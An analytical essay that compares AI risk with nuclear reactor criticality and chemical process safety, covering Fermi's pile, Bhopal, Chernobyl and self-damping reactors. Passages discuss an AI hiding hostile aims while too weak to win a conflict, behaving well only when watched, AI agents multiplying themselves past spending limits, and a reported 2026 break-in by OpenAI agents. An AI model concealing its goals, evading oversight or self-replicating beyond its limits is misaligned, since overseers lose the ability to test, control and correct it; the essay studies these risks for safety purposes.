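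*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* argues that AI could in one respect be an easier problem than a nuclear reactor. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who knew exactly what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks. The paper says nobody is anywhere near knowing that much. It also lists ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. A warhead does not copy itself, improve itself or make plans, and its designers can calculate roughly how powerful it will be before they build it.

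Kraus replies that this list is just one more analogy, and that others are as easy to draw. His example is that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, while superintelligence would descend from comparatively harmless chat assistants. He wrote that in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in makes the chat assistant half of his comparison less convincing. His general complaint still holds, and Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree with it, since they write that the analogies "only apply in narrow ways".

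### Whether AI has a threshold like the pile's

The reactor comparison depends on the assumption that AI has something like a critical point. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect a sharp divide between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to bring back under control. He suggests they may assume that machine intelligence will leap ahead at some point, as human intelligence surpassed that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger. If no such leap occurs, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

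Workers built Fermi's pile one brick at a time, the rod moved by inches, and the multiplication factor rose slowly. But the reaction levels off at a factor of 0.999 and keeps growing at 1.001. Steady progress in AI is therefore compatible with a sudden change in what AI does, though it is not evidence that such a change is coming. Fermi could calculate his thresholds, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares place the AI disaster at "some unknown point" and give no figure comparable to his 1.0006. They argue that this ignorance should itself be alarming. In a dialogue they wrote for the supplement, one speaker sees no reason to stop stacking bricks while scientists disagree about how many would be dangerous, and the other replies that the disagreement is the reason to stop.

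In his 2026 essay Yudkowsky argues that even gradual change can be too fast to correct. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans came through faster, and although they arrived gradually, one battalion after another, France could not redesign its defences between the first battalion and the second. Some commenters objected that the line was meant to channel an attack through the Low Countries, though one of them added that this did not fatally undermine the argument. In the simple model, whether a process can be corrected depends on both *a* and *T*, so even a smooth exponential can grow too fast for a slow response.

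His second argument depends less on speed. Lending a man ten dollars is no test of whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can tell which sum is worth stealing. Likewise, an AI that could not win a conflict with people has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, so its good behaviour reveals little about a successor that could win. This would create a real threshold even if ability improved smoothly. But the argument assumes that the AI has aims at odds with ours and reasons carefully enough to hide them. A system that just makes mistakes would make them in the safe tests too.

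Several alignment researchers think developers can learn a good deal before that point. Commenters on the essay quote Paul Christiano, who expects to learn a lot from "experiments and trial and error", and Joe Carlsmith, who notes that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone and might catch AI systems in the attempt. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that the safe and deadly conditions differ, but says they may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

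Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied that people can learn from experiments and only doubts that they will learn enough. The dispute is then about how much people will learn, as another commenter observed, and historical analogies cannot establish that. Careful people sometimes generalise badly from earlier experience, as with Viking and the Maginot Line, but they often generalise well, as many bridges and aircraft show.

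The years before superintelligence may matter as much. A comment on *The Problem* argues that if AI systems roughly as good as people at software, research and computer security exist for several years first, stronger systems will emerge into a very different world, where the earlier ones are already present. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that even a modest engineering problem is deadly if the first full-scale attempt has to work. Its example is an inventor who can learn from his predecessors' steam-powered pumps but has never heard of brakes, and who will die if he builds his steam engine incorrectly. The reply holds if everything depends on one attempt, but the other side disputes that. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, notes that most of this case took shape between 2005 and 2008, and that many people who have joined the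 field since then do not accept it.

Physics also limits the comparison. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, according to Homo Deus Lab, because its fuel is only 3 to 5 per cent enriched, against about 90 per cent for a weapon. A runaway can still cause a meltdown or a steam explosion, as at Chernobyl, but Yudkowsky and Soares oversimplify when they write that a reactor pushed 0.65 per cent further "explodes". Crossing the second threshold makes a reaction very fast, but how far it then goes depends on what damps it, and in some reactors the heat of the surge does so. Yudkowsky and Soares know this, and they list designing a reactor to slow down as it overheats among the things its builders have to understand. AI research might also damp itself, for example if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

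People who hold this view reply that a limit can still be dangerously high. A bullet has a maximum speed, but it can still go through skin. *Don't Worry*, an essay on Anders Sandberg's blog, adds that people can remove the damping on purpose. Uranium in the ground does not sustain a chain reaction, but engineers learned to sustain one by slowing the neutrons down or using an isotope that fast neutrons can split. *Building a Reactor*, by the reactor developer USNC, explains that weapon designers also try to overcome the negative feedback that would otherwise cut the reaction short. AI companies have a commercial reason to remove damping too, because whatever slows down AI research also slows down their product.

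## The safety engineers' view that control must be designed in separately

Safety engineers agree with LeCun that people can control dangerous machinery, and with Wiener that making a machine does not give them that control. They treat the ability to control a system as a separate design requirement, alongside output and cost. Designers have to meet this requirement before anybody starts the system, and produce evidence that they have met it.

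Nuclear regulators require developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance, a principle known as "affirmative safety". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, calls this a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Under such a rule, neither having built a system nor having had no problems with it so far counts as evidence that the developer can control it.

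### Removing the hazard

In 1974 hot cyclohexane leaked from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and exploded. The plant held a great deal of it because each pass through the reactors converted only a little, and the rest had to go round again. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who worked for ICI, gave a lecture in 1977 titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers usually identified a hazard and then added equipment to contain it. Kletz argues in *Inherently Safer Plants* that they should first try to avoid the hazard by changing the design, an approach called inherent safety.

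The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) lists four methods: minimising the amount of hazardous material, substituting something less hazardous, moderating the conditions (by diluting or chilling the material, for instance) and simplifying the plant. Kletz's example of minimising is replacing a large reaction pot with a long thin tube. In theory, a pipe 5 centimetres across can carry 20,000 tonnes a year, and its narrow bore limits the leak if it breaks. One plant had two valves on different floors, which needed two operators who could misunderstand each other. Engineers simplified the plant by moving one valve near the other.

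His best example of substitution concerns drinking water. Waterworks that control acidity with sulphuric acid can add too much. If they use carbon dioxide instead, the excess doesn't dissolve, so they cannot overdose the water even if nobody is watching the gauge.

In the earlier cooling example, operators lost control of any disturbance above 200 units. If the vessel holds only enough material to release 150 units of heat, the disturbance cannot reach 200, whether the operators respond in two minutes or ten. Moderating the conditions slows the disturbance's growth, which gives the operators more time to respond.

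If designers cannot remove a hazard, they prefer passive safeguards, such as a thick wall, which work without any device operating. Their next choice is active safeguards, such as alarms, sprinklers and emergency stops, and their last is procedural ones, which depend on people following rules and training. Kletz illustrates most of this order with fire. A non-flammable material is best. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A water spray is active, so someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open.

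AIChE considers inherent and passive safeguards the most reliable but still wants all four kinds in a plant. It also warns that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards, and that reducing one hazard may increase another. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Regulators do sometimes require an inherent safeguard. A US rule, for example, requires that the physics of a power reactor counteract a rapid increase in reactivity.

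### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made the insecticide carbaryl at Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, between half a tonne and a tonne of water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of MIC. The reaction produced heat, which made it run faster. Shortly after midnight the tank's safety valve opened, and the gas spread over the city as people slept. According to the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the gas reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately. The Indian government's later count, given in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), was 15,248 dead and 554,895 injured.

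Investigators still disagree about how the water got in. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur, while the reliability engineer Kenneth Bloch thinks operators were trying to wash out a blocked valve directly above the tank. But the company's inquiry and the Indian government's inquiry largely agreed about the state of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Kind | What it would have done | State that night |
|---|---|---|---|
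| A small stock of MIC | Inherent | Left less to react and escape | 41 tonnes in one tank |
| Strong tank | Passive | Contained the pressure | Did not burst, but the safety valve released the gas |
| Refrigeration to 0°C | Active | Slowed the reaction | Off since June; MIC at 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Active | Warned operators early | Disconnected |
| Scrubber | Active | Neutralised gas with caustic soda | On standby since October |
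| Flare tower | Active | Burned the remaining gas | Out of service, with a section of pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Active | Absorbed escaping gas | Could not reach the outlet, 30 metres up |
| Metal plates inserted in pipes before washing | Procedural | Kept water out of the tank | Not inserted |

The plant lacked the inherent safeguard from the start. The first cause the Indian inquiry listed was the "needless storage of large quantities" of MIC, and Kletz later described such stocks as convenient but not essential. The plant used at most about three tonnes a day, so this one tank held enough for nearly two weeks or longer. Union Carbide could also have avoided MIC altogether. IChemE's *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway* describes a process that combines the same raw materials in a different order without producing MIC, though it costs more to run. The company's newest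 process instead used MIC as the key intermediate because this was more efficient.

Refrigeration moderates a hazard only while the machine runs. Union Carbide wrote in a report, quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide*, that a lower temperature would have slowed the reaction and "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". Chemists' rough rule is that a reaction doubles in speed for every 10°C rise in temperature. By that rule, the reaction at Bhopal began three or four times as fast as it would have at 0°C.

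The operators had little warning. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), the tank's pressure had risen by about half in the 40 minutes before 11 p.m., but it was still within the normal range, so the operator assumed nothing was wrong. By 12:15 a.m. the pressure was rising rapidly, and it soon reached the top of the gauge.

Better maintenance alone might not have been enough. Even a fully working scrubber would probably have been too small for that much gas, and nobody knows whether the flare could have handled the rest. A tank holding one tonne of MIC could have released at most one tonne, even if every machine in the plant had been broken.

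The plant had stopped making MIC in October and was due to close by the end of the year. The safeguards were left to deteriorate as if the danger had ended with production, but the tank still held 41 tonnes of MIC.

### Layers that fail together

Bhopal had several lines of defence, at least on paper. Nuclear engineers call such layering defence in depth. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes it as a series of independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed. The levels range from preventing abnormal operation, through detecting and correcting it, to limiting the effects of radiation after an accident.

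The benefit depends on the word "independent". If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures have nothing to do with one another, two layers fail together one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand. Suppose instead that some shared cause, such as a power cut, disables every layer at once with probability *c*. If each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* layers fail is

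c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Adding layers reduces only the second term. In the table, a shared cause is assumed to occur one time in a hundred, and *q* is set so that a single layer still fails one time in ten.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 93 |
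| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |

Someone who multiplied the five separate figures would think the plant a thousand times safer than it was. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience that shared causes contribute significantly to safety system failures in power plants.

At Bhopal, the failure of a single pump could disable several safeguards. In March 1985 Union Carbide listed seven safeguards against a release from the tanks. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* shows how many of them depended on the pump that circulated the MIC. Without it the refrigeration could not work, so the tank warmed up and set off the temperature alarm, which could then no longer warn of a chemical reaction. Operators also could not send contaminated MIC to the scrubber or to an empty tank. These pumps failed several times a year. From that failure rate, the analysis predicts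 about one release in the first ten years of operation, whereas many companies would now demand a frequency nearer one in ten million years. The analysis uses a method introduced in 2001 and, by its own account, benefits from hindsight, but anyone could have found the safeguards' shared dependence on the pump in 1980 by tracing the pipes.

Repairs can create shared causes of failure that were not in the original design. In *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, Bloch and Vaughen (2024) trace the use of the nitrogen that flowed through the tanks to prevent fire. The nitrogen also kept out damp air, so engineers saved money by making the vent pipes of carbon steel, which rusts, instead of the stainless steel specified in the company's standard. Later the transfer pumps proved unreliable, so operators used nitrogen pressure to push the MIC out. To build up the pressure they had to close a valve, which interrupted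 the flow that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted, and the rust turned MIC vapour into a solid that blocked them. Staff then began washing the pipes out with water, so a series of steps that each solved a real problem brought water to a tank that had to be kept dry.

### Whether safeguards can ever be enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however many safeguards their owners add. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. Each new safeguard adds another part that can interact with the others.

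Perrow also thought the two properties make opposite demands on an organisation. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, because no manual covers every combination of faults. A tightly coupled system needs rehearsed responses under central command, because operators have no time to improvise. He doubted any organisation could do both, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He was more tolerant of chemical plants, and later blamed the Bhopal disaster on managers who had not tried very hard.

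From the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. On American aircraft carriers, crews land jets every minute or so on a crowded, moving deck. The researchers found that crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but deferred under pressure to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt the landings. Crews trained constantly, and officers rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes.

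That is good evidence against the strongest version of Perrow's claim. But the crews had decades of practice with a familiar process, and the navy paid for a lot of spare capacity. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for the same virtues in the American nuclear forces and found a series of close calls, some of which involved the safeguards. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling over its radar station at Thule in Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. A nuclear explosion there could have been mistaken for an attack on the station.

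Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides put too much weight on whether parts and people are reliable. A system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt as a landing, and the software switched off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. A second set of identical sensors and software would not have prevented the loss.

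In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Designers first state what the system must never do, such as cut its engines in mid-air. They then check that some controller, human or automatic, can enforce each limit. The controller needs a goal, a means of acting, information about the state of the process and an accurate model of how the process behaves. Managers and regulators are controllers too. Leveson argues that so many safeguards at Bhopal were out of service at the same time because the same pressure to cut costs had weakened them all.

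Her reply to Perrow is that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system is, so they can reduce both. This is reasonable, and close to Kletz's advice to simplify. But Perrow is still right about systems whose owners will not simplify them, and her method can only enforce limits that somebody thought to write down.

### Inherent safety for AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, come closest to Kletz's approach. They regard agency, the capacity to plan and act in pursuit of goals, as the main source of danger, and propose building a powerful AI without it. Developers would train this "Scientist AI" to explain the world rather than pursue goals in it. One component would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

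The Scientist AI proposal includes precautions against agency re-emerging. A forecast can influence the event it predicts, as an election forecast might, and a system could come to use its forecasts to steer events. So users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist. The training objective would also stay fixed, whatever effect the system's answers had on the world.

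Bengio and colleagues also suggest milder measures for AI systems that do act, similar to those on the chemical engineers' list. Developers can restrict a system's knowledge to one field, limit what it can do, or let it plan only a short way ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of least privilege, which is another way of minimising.

Under AIChE's definition, a process is inherently safe only if nobody can defeat the safeguard without changing the process itself. A Scientist AI might not meet this definition, because someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and have a simple program carry out each answer. Together they would amount to an agent, even though the Scientist AI is safe by itself. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. This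 may well be useful, but in that role the system is an active safeguard, like the scrubber at Bhopal, and the hazard is still there.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues propose keeping capable models but changing how developers make them. Developers now teach a model most of what it knows before aligning it with human values, which Aydin and colleagues compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". They also liken it to the way builders of early nuclear reactors added safety devices to designs with inherent weaknesses, until Chernobyl showed that this was not enough. Aydin and colleagues want developers to rewrite the training text so that it conveys values from the first word. The text would present knowledge as the experience of a single "I", who learns from teachers and relatives and moves from simple ideas to hard ones.

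Aydin and colleagues hope that a model's skills and values would then be much harder to separate. They offer the idea for discussion and report no experiment. The nuclear comparison helps to expose a weakness in their plan. Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so an existing model would do it and pass on the values it had acquired in the old way. They suggest that the new method could at least be an extra layer of security alongside the old one. But if the existing model's values contain an unnoticed flaw, both layers may share it.

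Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. One of them recommends holding AI developers to the nuclear standard of proof. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) would require a safety case before each new stage of development. Hatz finds the writers on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, though they acknowledge that AI models are hard to interpret and that safety goals for them may be ambiguous. Both problems make evidence harder to produce, and AI developers have no calculated threshold like Fermi's to show a regulator.

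The main doubt about inherent safety for AI is commercial. AIChE points out that no one can make petrol without a fire hazard, because petrol is useful because it burns. Agency in AI poses a somewhat similar problem, since people buy AI agents to act for them without much supervision. Removing that agency would remove the reason to buy them, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building such agents.

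Kletz wanted designers to ask whether they could manage with less dangerous material instead of accepting whatever quantity the process called for. He never wanted to ban plants that needed large stocks, but even a refinery can keep less petrol on site. An AI company could similarly ask how much agency each job requires. A system needs to be able to act if it is to write and test software overnight for a customer, but it doesn't need to send emails to assess a researcher's hypothesis.

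Even when a safer design works, companies may not adopt it. Kletz describes a rotating device called Higee, which does the work of a distillation column with far less liquid inside and can halve the cost of the equipment. Very few Higee units were in use, even at the company that invented them, because managers distrusted the machinery and did not want to risk delaying a whole project for a small saving. A Scientist AI would be harder to sell, since many customers would have to give up the part of the product they wanted most.

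## Does the process slow itself down as it grows?

The cooling example used a constant growth rate, but in most real processes the rate changes as the process grows. If the rate falls, the process may level off before it does harm, even if nobody responds. If it rises, operators have less time to respond with each doubling.

The three views first disagree on this question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, because organisations are slow to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI research to speed itself up. Safety engineers would want developers to show whether the process slows itself down or speeds itself up before they start it, because two machines that do the same job can differ in this, as two nuclear reactors did in April 1986. A reactor in Idaho shut itself down after engineers cut off its cooling at full power on 3 April. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded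 on 26 April after operators pressed its emergency shutdown button.

### Steam at Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that produced 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power. Graphite blocks slowed the neutrons so that they could split more uranium. Water flowed up through more than 1,600 tubes of fuel, boiling as it carried the heat away. Mercier (2021) explains that because the graphite did nearly all the slowing, the water affected the reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water, so it absorbs far fewer neutrons. More power therefore made more steam, which left more neutrons free to split uranium, and the power rose further.

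Engineers measure such effects as changes in reactivity, which is how far the multiplication factor is above or below 1. Losing all its water would have lowered the reactivity of an RBMK with fresh fuel by twice the 0.65 per cent gap between Fermi's two thresholds. In an RBMK that had been running for years, the same loss would have raised reactivity by four to five times that gap.

These figures come from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. A new RBMK contained about 240 extra absorbers, and while these were in place, boiling weakened the reaction. As the fuel burned, operators removed the absorbers, which let them get more energy from each load of uranium but made boiling strengthen the reaction. Engineers at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had been measuring this change since 1973. By April 1986, Unit 4 had one extra absorber left.

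Even then, the reactor damped a surge when it was running at full power. Hot uranium captures more neutrons without splitting, and at high power this outweighed the effect of the steam. At low power, a given rise in power changed the density of the water much more, so the effect of the steam was the larger of the two. A crew that lowered the power out of caution therefore made the reactor more dangerous. Mercier and Borysenko (2023), in *Technical note*, use a pair of equations to show that the same push can take such a reactor to a higher final power if it starts from a lower one.

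### The night of the test

The plant's engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down. They began lowering the reactor's power early on 25 April and planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts. In the afternoon the grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep generating, so the reactor ran at about half power until 11.10 p.m.

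At 12.28 a.m., as the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped to 30 megawatts. Investigators never established why. After such a drop, xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. The operators pulled out more and more control rods to make up for it, and by 1.03 a.m. they had raised the power to 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent of full power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test programme, decided this was enough.

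The operators then turned on two more pumps, as the plan required. The extra flow left less steam in the core, which lowered the reactivity, so they withdrew still more rods. The water entering the core was now within about three degrees of boiling, so a small rise in power could turn much of it into steam.

The operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Calculations after the accident gave about eight. The operators had no dial showing the number, because the computer that calculated it stood some 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes. They also believed this margin was meant to help them spread the power evenly through the core. According to the IAEA group, they did not know that withdrawing rods made the steam effect stronger.

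| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:23:04 | Operators shut off steam to the turbine; four of the eight pumps begin to slow |
| 1:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button, with power near 200 megawatts |
| 1:23:43 | Alarms for high power and for its rate of rise; power passes 530 megawatts |
| 1:23:47 | Steam pressure jumps; flow from the pumps outside the test falls by 40 per cent |
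| 1:23:49 | Alarm for a burst fuel tube |
| 1:24 | Severe shocks; the rods stop before they are fully in |

An account of the accident in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade journal, gives estimates of the peak ranging from 140 to 400 times full power. The steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes and jammed the rods. By then the rods hardly mattered, and the reaction stopped mainly because it had blown its fuel apart and thrown about 30 per cent of it into the space beneath the core. Thirty-one people died as an immediate consequence.

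### The rods that added power

Each control rod had an absorbing section at the top and 4.5 metres of graphite below it. When an operator withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. A full insertion took 18 seconds. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core first sped up, while the absorber was still several metres away.

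Nearly all the control rods were fully out that night. If most had been partly in, the graphite would have mattered little, because the rods' absorbing sections would have started to work at once. Xenon had also poisoned the middle of the core so heavily that the top and bottom were running almost as two separate reactors, and the graphite was entering the bottom one.

Mercier simulated a small block of such a core, with seven fuel channels and two rods. With xenon in the upper half, lowering the rods raised the multiplication factor by about 0.004, roughly six-tenths of the way from Fermi's first threshold to his second. Without the xenon, lowering the same rods reduced it by about 0.0034. The model is too simple to give reliable exact figures, but the important result is the change of sign. The shutdown system worked in most conditions, but it sped up the reaction in the conditions the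 crew had created.

Engineers discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods could at first increase reactivity, while they were starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but never made them. The IAEA group found that people had generally assumed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

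### What INSAG-7 changed, and what is still in dispute

In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident had been caused by an "extremely improbable combination of violations" by the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group accepted this explanation in its first report, INSAG-1. But five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, had written to his director that the design of the core was at fault. The institute had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl.

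By 1992 the group had largely come to agree with Volkov. Several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. Soviet experts had said that the crew were forbidden to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, but nobody had forbidden it. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling, as the regulations allowed. INSAG-1 had also said that the reactor would have been saved if the crew had not blocked a safety circuit that would have shut it down as soon as the turbine stopped. But that circuit would have inserted the same rods, and the group now thought that this might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier.

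INSAG-7 shifted most of the blame from the operators to a design whose physics made the reactor unstable, and to the people who had known about the faults and not fixed them. It still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". They had let the control rod margin fall too low, and when they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot.

Nobody has settled what set off the final surge. A commission of the Soviet regulator, whose report the IAEA printed alongside the group's own, found no rise in power before the operator pressed the shutdown button and concluded that pressing it started the accident. The commission could not establish why he pressed it. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the work was over and the crew simply wanted to shut the reactor down. He had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but he was in the room,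 and the instruments also recorded nothing alarming until the rods began to move. The other main theory is that the slowing pumps let boiling start at the bottom of the core.

Simulations have not shown which of these explanations is correct. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that the rods would have added reactivity in almost any core whose power dipped in the middle, as Unit 4's did. An Italian analysis, *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* (1991), attributes most of the added reactivity to steam and only a minor part to the rods. D'Angelo (1997) reproduced the first seconds of the simulation printed with INSAG-7, but could not then reproduce the high-power alarms. Bazulin and Fedosov (2026), in *The Role of Reactivity Effects in the Chernobyl Accident*, concluded that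 they could explain the accident only by combining the effects of the rods, the steam, the hot graphite, the burning-off of xenon and the loss of water from the rods' own cooling channels.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The rods may have started the surge, and the steam may have driven nearly all the rest of it, so both the commission and the Italian analysis could be right. The group itself thought it hardly mattered which fault came first, since several others, such as a failed pump, could have started much the same accident. A reactor that damped surges at 200 megawatts would have survived most of these triggers.

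### Reactors that damp themselves

In most American power reactors, steam weakens the reaction. These reactors use water both to carry off heat and to slow the neutrons, so when the water boils, fewer neutrons are slow enough to split uranium. Engineers from Argonne National Laboratory demonstrated this in the early 1950s with BORAX-I, a small reactor in Idaho. They repeatedly made its power surge, and boiling cut each surge short. In 1954 they deliberately caused a much larger surge, expecting to melt a few fuel plates, but it melted most of the core and wrecked the reactor. Boiling still weakened the reaction, but not enough to prevent the damage.

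On 3 April 1986, Argonne's Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho shut itself down. It used liquid sodium as a coolant and produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. In the first of two tests that day, engineers disabled the automatic shutdown, ran the reactor at full power and switched off the main pumps. The sodium leaving the core, normally at about 470°C, became about 200 degrees hotter within about a minute. The core expanded as it heated up, so more neutrons escaped without hitting any uranium. The power fell, and then the temperature did too. Without anyone moving a control rod, the chain reaction had almost stopped within about five minutes.

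Later that day they brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the flow in the secondary loop, which normally carried the heat away. The sodium around the core warmed by a few tens of degrees, the core expanded, and the power died away again. Neither test damaged the fuel.

The designers made it easier for the reactor to shut itself down by choosing metal fuel. Most reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat badly and so runs far hotter than the coolant. When the power drops, oxide fuel cools a lot and captures fewer neutrons, which tends to push the power back up. Metal fuel is never much hotter than the sodium, so this effect was small. It took careful design to make a reactor that could control itself for five minutes, and it still needed the natural circulation of sodium to carry away the heat that spent fuel gives off after the reaction ends.

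TRIGA research reactors show how fast such feedback can be. One stood at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1966 to 1987. It ran steadily at 1 megawatt, but its operators could pulse it to 2,000 megawatts by shooting a control rod out of the core with compressed air. This took the reactor past prompt criticality, the condition that Fermi had to avoid. The power rose for a few thousandths of a second, then fell because of the feedback before any person or machine could have pushed the rod back.

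TRIGA fuel contains hydrogen, which slows the neutrons. When the fuel gets hot, the hydrogen atoms vibrate harder and start to give energy to passing neutrons instead of taking it away, and faster neutrons split less uranium. The hydrogen is in the same material that heats up, so there is no delay. A pulse releases about as much energy as the reactor normally produces in 20 seconds. Berkeley's operators routinely crossed the threshold because beyond it the growth rate fell as the power rose.

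American designers must provide this kind of feedback in every power reactor. General Design Criterion 11 requires that, in the power operating range, "the net effect of the prompt inherent nuclear feedback characteristics tends to compensate" for a rapid increase in reactivity. "Net" allows one effect to be positive if the others outweigh it, "prompt" excludes feedback that acts too late, and "inherent" excludes the control rods. Feedback can also be too strong, because a reactor that loses reactivity sharply when heated also gains it sharply when cooled. TU Delft's *LWR Dynamics and Control part 2* (2016), a course text, therefore recommends coefficients that are always negative but small.

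The Soviet rule in force when engineers designed Unit 4 was stricter in one way, because it covered "any operating conditions", including low power. But it described negative feedback only as desirable, and allowed a positive power coefficient if the designers explicitly proved that the reactor would still be safe. The regulator's commission found that the design documents did not even list the departure from the rule.

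After the accident, engineers put 80 or more extra absorbers back into each RBMK and switched to richer fuel. These changes reduced the steam effect, but the IAEA group pointed out that the richer fuel would keep helping only if the plants did not use it to run each load for longer.

### What could slow an AI agent

An AI agent can amplify itself by starting other agents to share its work, which then start others. Spending limits, caps on how many requests a program may make each minute, and the shortage of chips to run on usually slow this growth.

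Suppose that every agent starts one more each hour. A single agent would become 1,024 after ten hours and about a million after twenty. A spending limit that allows only 1,000 agents would stop the growth a little before the tenth hour. This works, but the limit is a setting that somebody can change, so it is not what chemical engineers call an inherent safeguard. If the agents earn more than they cost, their owner has a reason to raise it. RBMK operators removed their absorbers for a similar reason.

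The shortage of chips comes closer to a limit that slows growth. Nobody can raise the world's supply within a few weeks, because new chips need factories and new data centres need power, but companies spend enormous sums to raise it over a few years. The shortage may not limit a single agent at all, since more capacity is usually for sale.

Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, is also an external brake. It is harder to remove than a spending limit, because thousands of organisations would have to drop their caution and no single owner can make them. But it slows only what AI does in the outside world, and has little effect on what a company does with AI inside its own laboratory.

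If the process slows itself down as it grows, diminishing returns are the most likely reason. Ten agents that all need to consult one another form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950, so a growing team may spend more and more of its effort on coordination. Managers of human teams handle this problem by dividing the work so that most people never need to talk to each other, and an agent that plans well could do the same. Whether returns diminish fast enough to slow the process matters most in AI research.

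### AI that speeds up AI research

When AI does AI research, each improvement makes the researchers faster, but the easy improvements come first, so the next one takes more work.

A simple model puts a number on the contest. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI gets out of a given chip, and *R* the total research effort that people and machines have ever put in:

S = Rʳ

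The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling *S* always takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it. Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research a day. The work is harder by a factor of 2^(1/r) but goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

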